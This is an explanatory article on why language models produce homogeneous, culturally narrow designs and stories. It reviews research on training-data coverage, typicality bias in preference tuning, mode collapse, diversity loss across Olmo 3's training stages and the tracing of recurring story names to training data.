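# Generative biases in language-model design work: inherited training-data bias, cultural narrowness and the pull toward familiar solutions

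## What the biases are and how a model arrives at a design

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce web pages, product concepts, software architectures and recipes on request. These are design tasks, meaning requests with an open brief and many acceptable answers. Models tend to respond with something close to what is common in their training data, and often with something that fits a Western setting better than others. These tendencies are loosely called "generative biases". "Bias" here has its statistical sense of a regular departure from some reference and does not imply prejudice.

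A model asked to design a landing page for a bakery in Lagos might produce a wide photograph of a sourdough loaf with a slogan centred over it, a row of cards underneath and an "Order now" button. The page is competent but can still have three separate faults. The next bakery to ask may get nearly the same page. The layout may be there only because it is the most common one on the web. And the page may depict a European or American bakery that sells sourdough, whereas a Lagos bakery might sell soft Agege loaves priced in naira.

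Repetition is the best measured of these biases. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 build ten pages for each of 100 web page briefs. They measured the diversity of each set of ten as an effective number, which is the number of equally common, completely different pages that would be just as diverse. Ten pages came to about 2.4 when they compared screenshots and about 2.2 when they compared the underlying structure. All ten pages for a brief used the same supplied text and pictures, which made some similarity in the screenshots unavoidable, but the structural score excludes that content. Higher scores were possible, since the same model reached about 4 on both measures when it received a different list of design features for each page.

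Anthropic, a model developer, has acknowledged the pull toward common choices. Its post *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) describes landing pages that, without guidance, almost always come out in the Inter typeface with purple gradients on white, but it gives no counts. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of cultural narrowness very similar to the Lagos one. A request for a Japanese retail chain's site produced a sparse, minimalist page, with an explanation that presented the sparseness as Japanese taste, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense pages. The paper is an analysis of risks based on 63 documents and a trial of six tools, so it shows that the fault occurs but not how often.

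Within-model repetition is similarity among the answers one model gives to the same prompt, and between-model similarity is similarity among the answers different models give to it. The difference matters to anyone who switches models to avoid a stock design, because the new model may produce the same one. Homogenization is a loss of variety across a whole set of works. It can happen even if each work improves, as when a city's bakeries all get better websites that look more alike.

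A model's cultural default is the culture it assumes when the brief doesn't indicate one, as when "in Lagos" is deleted. Contextual narrowness is a failure of the answer to change when the place, user or purpose in the brief changes. A model shows it if the page hardly changes when "in Lagos" is restored or replaced with "in Lahore". A model could have an American default and still respond well to the word "Lagos".

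### From training text to a finished page

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the model as a probability distribution over a tree in which each branch is a possible next token and each complete path is a finished text, such as a landing page. Training sets the probabilities on the branches, which sampling then uses to choose a path.

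Most developers don't publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for one family of models. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web crawls and academic PDFs. Training then continues in two shorter stages, first on selected code, mathematics and question-answering material and then on long documents, to produce a base model.

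A skew can enter here because the web has more pages about some places than others. If American bakeries outnumber Nigerian ones in the corpus, a model that learned the frequencies perfectly would still produce mostly American bakeries. Developers also change what is common in the data when they select it. The Olmo team, for example, removed duplicates and added extra copies of text it rated as higher quality. Rios-Sialer distinguishes such gaps in the data from a further effect, in which a model exaggerates whatever was already dominant. This exaggeration is one form of mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few of the many it could give.

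Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. Other models often write those answers, and their habits can pass to the new model along with their skills. Preference tuning trains the model toward answers that human or machine judges prefer. If the judges favour familiar text over unusual text of equal quality (typicality bias), the model shifts toward familiar text too. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Even when several approaches score equally well, this can concentrate probability on the one that was most likely at the start.

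In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examine which stage of training narrows a model's output. They could follow three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model from a common base because the Olmo team released a checkpoint from each stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

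| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different stages, so the table rules out a single stage as the cause. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since only two models wrote the fine-tuning answers for Think, while Instruct's came from a broader mix of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is confounded because Instruct started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost variety.

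None of the 15 tasks was a design task in the sense used here. The closest was story writing, where the effective number fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though a model acting as judge chose the new stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Think version's stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. A bakery owner comparing two pages with different slogans could easily miss that kind of sameness.

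Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, ran a similar check on the earlier OLMo 2 with a different measure of diversity, based on how hard each answer is for a base model to predict when it is given the others. Diversity fell at every stage, including reinforcement learning, so the small recovery in Olmo 3 Think is not a general rule. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

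Sampling comes last. The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and a setting called temperature, *T*, governs how the scores become probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose a model choosing a typeface for a page gives Inter a probability of 60%, Roboto 30% and Lora 10% at a temperature of 1 (the numbers are invented). At 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution but never changes the order, so no setting makes Lora the most likely choice. It also flattens the distribution for every other token on the page, including those where only one option makes sense, such as the closing bracket in a line of code. Rios-Sialer cites evidence that higher temperature adds incoherence faster than novelty, and Karouzos and colleagues cite work in which it failed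 to recover the variety lost in training.

The brief also affects the design. A one-line request leaves the typeface, layout, photographs and customers unspecified, and the model fills them in according to its learned probabilities.

### A skewed centre and a narrow spread

People who complain about generic design usually don't distinguish between what a typical answer looks like and how widely answers vary around it.

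If ten pages for the Lagos bakery all show Agege bread and naira prices in the same layout, the centre is fine but the spread is poor. They would still pass a test that only checks whether the average page looks Nigerian. If the pages instead show a Parisian pâtisserie, a Brooklyn sourdough shop, a Viennese coffee house and seven others just as varied, a test that only counts distinct answers would pass the set because the spread is wide, even though no page suits the client.

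Real outputs can be about right on the typical case and still miss much of the variation. Triaridis and colleagues had a model write weather reports for ten cities and compared them with the records. The reports for Phoenix, Arizona, repeatedly described hot weather, which is typical of the city, but the examples printed in the paper include none of the merely warm or rainy days found in the records. Across the cities, reports written from the prompt alone covered 21% of the combinations of conditions that occurred in 2017, compared with 83% for reports written to match combinations drawn from the previous year's records.

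Telling a model to avoid its default choice can shift it to a new default without making its output more varied. In an example from Anthropic's post, Claude was told to avoid Inter and other stock typefaces. It complied, but then tended to settle on Space Grotesk across generations.

### Fixation in human designers

People also get stuck on familiar solutions. In 1991 Jansson and Smith published experiments in which designers worked on briefs such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind users and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants saw only the brief. Others also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, and their designs repeated its features more often, including the flaws, even when they were told not to. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation, "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". Here the term is used more broadly to mean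 a designer's adherence to known examples or first ideas, which limits the solutions considered.

Design fixation also occurs outside the laboratory. Crilly (2019) describes in *Creativity and fixation in the real world* how the engineers of a permanently coupled train kept the buffers on its locomotive, though it would never shunt carriages, until the industrial designer Kenneth Grange questioned the need for them.

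The reason examples narrow people's ideas is less settled. In *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) contrast the usual explanation, unconscious copying, with a statistical one. In the statistical explanation, people reach for the most accessible ideas first, and an example that already contains those ideas removes them from the pool of ideas left to suggest. In one of their experiments, participants who saw examples at the start covered fewer categories of solution than those who saw them twenty minutes in.

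*Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept of design fixation to models, attributing it to unbalanced data and the model's architecture instead of human mental habits. The analogy partly holds, since earlier examples shape what a model produces and accessible answers come first. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that each token depends on the text before it, so an opening choice steers the rest. For example, a page that begins with a full-width photograph is more likely to continue with the standard layout.

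The analogy doesn't account for memory. Perttula and Liikkanen found that people's ideas grow more novel as a session goes on, because the obvious ones run out. Ten separate requests to a model each start afresh, with the obvious answer as likely as before, so the ten pages resemble the first ideas of ten similar people more than the output of one stuck designer. There is also no equivalent of the control group. Jansson and Smith compared designers who had seen the picture with designers who hadn't, but every language model has seen examples. A researcher can reproduce the 1991 experiment reasonably well by putting an example into one prompt and leaving it out of another, but that tests the effect of the prompt, not of the training data.

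The person using the model can also become fixated on the first page it returns. Shin and colleagues treat this fixation in one user's thinking as a separate harm from homogenization across the whole body of sites.

### When a familiar answer is the right one

The common layout is often what the bakery needs, because customers want the opening hours and address and find them faster where other sites put them. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, list further reasons to reuse known features: it saves time, clients accept it more readily, and a product refined over a long time may embody lessons that nobody wrote down. In aerospace or pharmaceuticals, a change can mean expensive re-certification. Ready-made toolkits such as Bootstrap and Tailwind had already made websites look alike before AI.

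Some of the narrowing in training is also an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss in diversity remained on one set of programming problems; the rest had been variety among wrong programs. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained. Dhingra (2026) concludes in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that variation in a model's output is good or bad only relative to the task's purpose.

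The repeated use of the full-width photograph is a bias only if other layouts would serve this brief about as well and the photograph appears more often in the model's designs than in some reference. The choice of reference matters a great deal. A model that draws mostly Western bakeries may accurately reflect the existing web while badly misrepresenting the bakeries of Lagos. A claim of cultural bias also needs a comparison across places or users, showing that the page changes too little or works worse for some of them.

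Detecting homogenization requires evidence from many users. A bakery owner who asks for one page and gets a good one has no complaint and cannot tell that other bakeries got the same one.

Researchers have looked for such evidence in different ways. Some work out mathematically how training should affect unusual answers, or search open training data for the source of a repeated answer. Others sample models repeatedly, compare the results with human designs, or audit software choices where they can run the alternatives. Researchers also run experiments with people who design with a model's help, survey published websites and papers, give models questionnaires about values, and examine generated work closely for cultural assumptions. Other experiments test ways to widen the range of answers.

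## Theory: why training favours typical answers

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why training might push a model toward typical answers. The corpus covers some places and kinds of work much better than others. The pretraining objective rewards likely continuations. Judges in preference tuning may favour familiar text, and the example answers in fine-tuning often come from a handful of other models. Several may operate at once, but they call for different remedies. For instance, a developer could correct the scores of biased judges but would need new data to fill a gap in the corpus.

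### Unequal coverage and the likelihood objective

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compares what the OLMo-7B model wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures with the text it was trained on. For cultures that appear often in the corpus, more of the answers contained items the model had memorised as belonging to that culture, while for some rarer cultures none did. Extremely common items appeared whatever culture the prompt named. By the same logic, a model trained on too little text about Agege bread could suggest sourdough instead.

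Unequal coverage can't explain why a model would exaggerate what is already common, and for that some researchers look to the training objective. As *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets it out, pretraining searches for the model parameters that maximise

Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens)

where the sum runs over every token of every training text. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) concludes that this objective trains a model to produce conventional wording and to favour common topics.

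A model that fits its training corpus perfectly reproduces the variety of the corpus as well as its skew. Suppose half the bakery pages in a corpus open with a photograph, 30% with a menu and 20% with a map. A model gets the best possible score by predicting exactly those proportions. If it gave the photograph a probability of 100%, the first page that opened with a menu would incur an infinite penalty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any exaggeration of the skew must therefore come from an imperfect fit, a change in the prompt or a later step.

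A theorem in *Stability as a Liability* (2026) seems to contradict this because it derives mode collapse from stable likelihood training, but the paper uses "collapse" to mean that the model puts almost all its probability on its training examples. Such a model would produce very little that is new, but its output would still be varied if the training examples were.

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to product ideas in *Innovating with Generative AI*. They argue that pretraining captures the aggregate of human knowledge instead of individual people's outlooks, so independent sessions all draw on one distribution, and that post-training then compresses this distribution toward its centre. The second step is needed to explain why the ideas are alike, because drawing repeatedly from a perfect aggregate would be like asking a different random person each time.

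### The typicality-bias model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a mathematical account of that compression. They start from findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. If raters bring this habit to their work, preference data will reward typical text even when the rest of the training goes perfectly. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer *y* as

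*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + *α* log *p*₀(*y*)

Here *q*(*y*) is the true quality of the answer and *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that a reference model, usually the base model, gives it. The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, because the model learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text. The weight *α* says how much familiarity adds to the score. (The full version has a noise term, which cancels out.)

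Preference tuning looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the reference model. The distance between the two is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and a coefficient *β* sets the price of moving. This problem has a known solution, in which the tuned model's probabilities are

*p*₁(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

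Putting the biased reward into this formula turns the logarithm back into a probability and gives

*p*₁(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) exp(*q*(*y*)/*β*)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. The tuned model's probabilities for these answers are then proportional to the reference model's probabilities raised to a power greater than one.

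Suppose three equally good concepts for the bakery page have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *α* equals *β*. The power is then 2, so the new probabilities are proportional to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of concepts, computed here as one divided by the chance that two draws match, falls from 2.6 to 2.0. If the penalty is a third as large, the power rises to 4 and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. With no typicality bias, the original probabilities do not change.

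A better answer can still overcome the bias. In the first version of the example, the rarest concept would be as likely as the most common one if its quality were about 1.8*β* higher, twice the margin needed with unbiased judges. Typicality bias therefore matters most when many answers are about equally good, as in most design tasks.

Among equally good answers, the formula works like a lower temperature, and *α* = *β* corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. But the formula acts on whole answers, while the temperature setting acts on one token at a time, so a user can't reverse the effect simply by raising the temperature. The formula also keeps equally good answers in the same order of probability, so if the account is right, the one most probable under the base model should remain the most probable after tuning.

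### Evidence that judges prefer the familiar

To estimate *α*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness separately from its overall helpfulness. From 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the chance that one beats the other. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Each standard deviation of difference in typicality raised the more typical answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

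A result this strong is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect only a preference for familiar answers. Correctness is only part of quality, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict. In that case, *α* partly measures quality.

The number also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the average log-probabilities of two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 per token, their totals differ by 20. The data support a positive *α* but don't show how much sharpening to expect.

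A looser check, which didn't hold correctness constant, covered four more preference datasets and five base models. The preferred answer was also the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, and none of the datasets is a collection of design judgments.

Models now do much of the judging, so a model that has learned to write predictably might reward predictable writing and make its successors more predictable still. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each training stage wrote short stories, then judged pairs of stories written by the other family. By an outside model's measure, post-training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less.

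The same training hardly changed which stories the models judged better. In the main estimates, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, though the data are consistent with growth of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, while Zephyr's did not. The results show no sign of a strong feedback loop, at least in these small models, but they have no bearing on human raters.

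It did expose a different problem with model judges. When asked which story was "more creative", the trained versions could no longer reliably pick a real story over the same words in scrambled order, and one Zephyr version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that uses a small model to score creativity.

### Collapse with unbiased judges

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning could narrow a model's output even if no judge preferred familiar answers. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue that the training objective itself favours a concentrated set of answers, regardless of the algorithm used to optimise it. They find this under common settings, including a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for correct answers.

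Under the formula above, if judges are unbiased and rewards are equal, the tuned model keeps the reference model's proportions, however lopsided they are. A weak penalty also turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. With *β* at 0.02, if the third bakery concept scores 0.9 and the others score 1.0, its probability falls from 20% to about 0.2%, even though few clients would notice the difference in quality.

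*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising the average reward. On this account, the penalty only counteracts the pressure towards collapse, so developers have to set it carefully. If either account is right, removing typicality bias from the ratings would not be enough to restore variety.

### Narrow teachers

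Supervised fine-tuning uses the same likelihood objective as pretraining, so a student model trained on another model's answers learns to match that teacher. If the teacher proposes the three bakery concepts with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, a student that matches it perfectly will propose them with the same probabilities. The student will then show the effects of the teacher's preference tuning, even though it was never preference-tuned itself.

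Small samples make this worse. If the student is trained on ten of the teacher's answers, there is about a one in three chance that the rarest concept is missing. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) notes that earlier studies found that students inherit and amplify the biases of narrow teachers, and that models trained repeatedly on model output gradually lose the rare cases. These findings fit Karouzos and colleagues' explanation for the early narrowing of Olmo 3 Think.

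### The argument that pretraining is to blame

Fortier and colleagues think sameness originates in pretraining, and that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences the base model already has. They tested this with metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, because a metaphor's central image is easy to identify.

The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about topics other than the five being tested. These metaphors taught the model the format without supplying an image for any of the five topics. When the researchers sampled 100 metaphors per topic, one image stood out for every topic except hope.

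Next, they trained the model on a single added example for each topic. When the example used the image the model already favoured most, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. An image that had ranked sixth reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not learn implausible food images from one example. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still most often called time a river. It needed five to seven copies of an implausible example to learn the image.

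Three base models, which had no fine-tuning, were also tested. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, Llama's answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs, respectively.

These experiments are good evidence that strong preferences exist before post-training. Fortier and colleagues also suggest that convergence may follow from the training objective itself, but they did not vary the objective or analyse the corpora in detail. A preliminary check found that an image's frequency in the corpus did not by itself predict convergence, which counts against the simplest version of the coverage account.

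Another possible explanation for the prompt's effect is that, in the training corpus, text that opens like a helpful assistant's reply is more likely to continue with a stock metaphor. A base model that narrows its answers after such an opening could then be predicting its corpus accurately. Fortier and colleagues themselves suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because its pretraining data contained more assistant-style text.

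One result is hard to explain with the typicality-bias account. The image that dominated in the Llama base model did not always dominate after post-training, although under the formula equally good answers should keep their order of probability. The raters may have seen real differences in quality, or the base model may favour different images depending on the wording of the prompt.

### Models that are too varied

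The accounts so far all predict too little variety, but Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that models can also have too much. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied. In the bakery example, tuning raises the chance of a match from 0.38 to 0.50, which makes the model about 1.3 times as repetitive as its reference.

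They tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, the structure of the programs was more uniform for both Gemma models than for human programmers, and more varied for both Qwen models. But the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety may have come from wrong answers.

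Fine-tuning on human answers moved the models toward the human level of repetition, whether they had started above or below it. Beyond about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio to the human level was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could make a model worse. On one survey, the model that had started closest to the human level became more than twice as repetitive as people early in fine-tuning.

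Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. If *C* is the chance that two answers match, then

|*C*(target) − *C*(model)| ≤ √KL(target‖model)

The likelihood objective pushes the right-hand side toward zero, so a model that fits its target closely enough must have nearly the right amount of variety. A model that fits less well can have too much variety or too little. This is a strong argument against the idea that the likelihood objective inherently narrows output. It is less useful for a whole web page, because small errors accumulate over the tokens and the limit soon becomes too loose to rule anything out.

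The theorem also doesn't protect against a bad target. Skobelev and colleagues separate the error due to limited data, which more data can shrink, from the gap between the objective's target and what people actually produce. Typicality bias belongs to that gap, so collecting more ratings from the same biased judges would not remove it, and more answers from a narrow teacher model would not widen the student model's range.

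### Telling the causes apart

The causes make different predictions about whether a base model already shows the skew, and about when variety falls.

| Main cause | Base model | When variety falls |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal coverage | Skewed about as much as the corpus | No further fall expected |
| Likelihood objective | More concentrated than the corpus | In pretraining, though it may take an assistant-style prompt to show it |
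| Narrow teachers | About as varied as the corpus | In supervised fine-tuning |
| Typicality bias in judges | About as varied as the corpus | In preference tuning |

Studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity most. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on poems, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning, so about 70% of the loss came before preference tuning, the stage their theory concerns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. As with Olmo 3, the answer probably depends on the data each developer used.

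The training stage at which diversity falls also can't establish the cause when models are trained on other models' output. A fall during supervised fine-tuning might reflect typicality bias that a teacher model acquired in its own preference tuning, and a base model might be skewed by chatbot text in its web training data.

In a cleaner test, researchers would pretrain a model on text from before chatbots became common, fine-tune it on answers written by many people, and then apply preference tuning with pairs matched for overall quality. They would sample the model with the same prompts after each stage. If, before preference tuning, the model's output was already less varied than the human-written text, neither teacher models nor biased judges could be the cause.

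## Tracing repeated answers to training data in open models

To trace a repeated answer to its source, a researcher has to search the model's training data and compare copies of the model saved at each stage of training, but most developers publish neither. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

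Without the training data, outsiders can only trace repeated answers indirectly. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Of the 32 words that earlier studies found language models overuse, almost all were more common in the post-trained version. In a preference test, texts with many of the words favoured by the post-trained version also beat texts with fewer. These results link the overuse to post-training but can't identify the training examples that caused it.

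Olmo 3 allows a more direct search because Ettinger and colleagues released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another equally open family of models, but the main tracing studies so far have used Olmo.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traced a habit in short stories written by language models. It provides evidence about how training produces repetition, but not about how often designs repeat. Stories suit this kind of tracing because searching billions of documents for the name "Elias" is far easier than searching them for a page layout.

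Hamilton and Mimno used five wordings of a bare request for a story, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model each answered every wording 1,000 times, which gave 20,000 stories. Hamilton and Mimno extracted the characters' names, professions and settings, then used a statistical cut-off to pick out the most widespread words. At least one of the resulting 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

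Hamilton and Mimno tested the obvious explanation, that the models had been trained on many stories about Elias and lighthouses. They checked 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, amateur stories from Reddit, and Olmo 3's training data, using a classifier to separate fiction from other text. The table gives some of their results in occurrences per million words.

| Word | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data | Stories by all four models | Stories by Olmo |
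|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 | 893 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 | 6,626 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 | 85 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 | 1,959 |

"Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the novels, but most of that came from Gemini's stories, which Olmo's training data can't explain. It is fairer to compare Olmo's stories with the stories in its own post-training data. "Elias" appeared in Olmo's stories at about 17 times the rate in those post-training stories, "Elara" at about 61 times and "lighthouse" at more than 190 times.

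Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. A model that reproduced this mix would use one or more of them in about 4% of its stories. The result therefore rules out the simplest explanation of repetition, that a model repeats whatever was most frequent in its training data.

Frequency may still matter. The three names rank in the same order in Olmo's stories as in its post-training data, with Elara the most common and Mara the least. The words also became more common with each stage of post-training, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference tuning and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. For preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the answer that the judge preferred, so the count doesn't show whether the judge tended to favor lighthouse stories. If these stories were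 just as common among the rejected answers, preference tuning would not have specifically rewarded them.

### How a rare story could become the default

The 4% figure covers stories written for all kinds of requests, many of them probably much more specific than "Write a story". The post-training data contains a lot of fan fiction about characters from Japanese media, video games and cartoons. A well-trained model would use those characters only when a user asked for them.

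The words' frequency in answers to bare requests, such as "Write a story", is more relevant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only 2,000 of the training stories answered such a request and 1,000 of those had a lighthouse. Lighthouses would then appear in little more than 1% of all the stories, yet a model that had learned the data perfectly would put one in half of its answers to bare requests. Hamilton and Mimno did find that the lighthouse stories were concentrated in clusters of generic fiction but didn't dominate any cluster.

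Hamilton and Mimno offer a different conjecture, which they leave for future work. Much of the other fiction in the post-training data involved copyrighted characters or adult content, so alignment training may have steered the model toward the "safest" stories that remained.

A third possibility is that the base model already favoured these stories. In Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiments, a single example was enough to make an image dominant if the base model already favoured it. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only the finished Olmo model, so their results can't show whether the same thing happened here. Typicality bias alone doesn't explain the names well, since names this rare in pretraining text should have been improbable in the base model, unless an assistant-style prompt had already made them likely.

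Rewards can also spread a habit beyond the setting where it began. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often, which the company traced to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Only OpenAI could have done this investigation, because nobody outside the company can inspect its reward signals.

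Finding the lighthouse stories in Olmo 3's post-training data may not show where the pattern began, because other models wrote much of that data and may already have tended to write such stories. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models were probably trained on similar preference data, which would explain why they share so many words, but they could not check this for the three closed models.

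A direct test would be to remove the 3,053 stories, repeat the training and ask for stories again. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a different habit. The researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on 10 billion tokens of either original or edited mid-training data. The model trained on the original data continued a paragraph that opened with "Okay" with "let's see", while one trained on an edited version used "Okay" to begin a question. Because the researchers changed the data themselves, they could attribute the new behaviour to the edit, whereas Hamilton and Mimno could only show that certain words occur in both the data and the output.

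Hamilton and Mimno also give no separate rate for Elias in the text from that middle stage, only rates for pretraining and post-training text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this part of the base model's training to prepare it for post-training.

### Different models, different favourite names

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* extends the evidence on names to 20 models and four languages but doesn't examine any training data. Except in some supplementary runs, each of its 44,782 stories had to include a set of five pictograms. These requests were more specific than Hamilton and Mimno's, but names still repeated. When the models were free to choose any names, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name about 7% of the time.

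These favourites don't reflect what parents call their children. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names was in the top five in a civil registry. In French, Leo came first in both lists but accounted for 16.6% of generated characters and only 0.7% of registered births.

The favourites also varied more between models than the lighthouse study might suggest. Gemma 3 27B favoured Tiber, a name specific to that model and found mostly in its English stories, while GPT-5.4 Nano favoured Mira. The lists of the 50 most common names in any two languages overlapped by only about 9% on average. Shared preference data could explain why Elara and Elias turn up in so many models, but it can't easily explain Gemma's use of Tiber.

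The study describes Hamilton and Mimno's work as an end-to-end attribution of the lighthouse pattern to its source documents. This overstates the result, because Hamilton and Mimno found documents that contain the pattern but argued that the frequency of those documents does not explain it. Removing the documents might not restore much variety. When the researchers used the prompt to ban each model's 20 favourite names, repetition fell overall, but new favourites emerged, such as Hemlock for Gemma. A model retrained without lighthouses might likewise start repeating another setting.

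### Following variety through training

A search for names can follow only habits that someone has already noticed. Karouzos and colleagues instead measured the variety of whole answers at each stage of Olmo 3's training. They used a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For the 16 answers to a prompt, the diversity score is

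*D* = 1 − average of cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) over all pairs of answers

where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of answer *i*. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a set of identical answers scores 0. Across the 15 tasks, the average score fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for Instruct.

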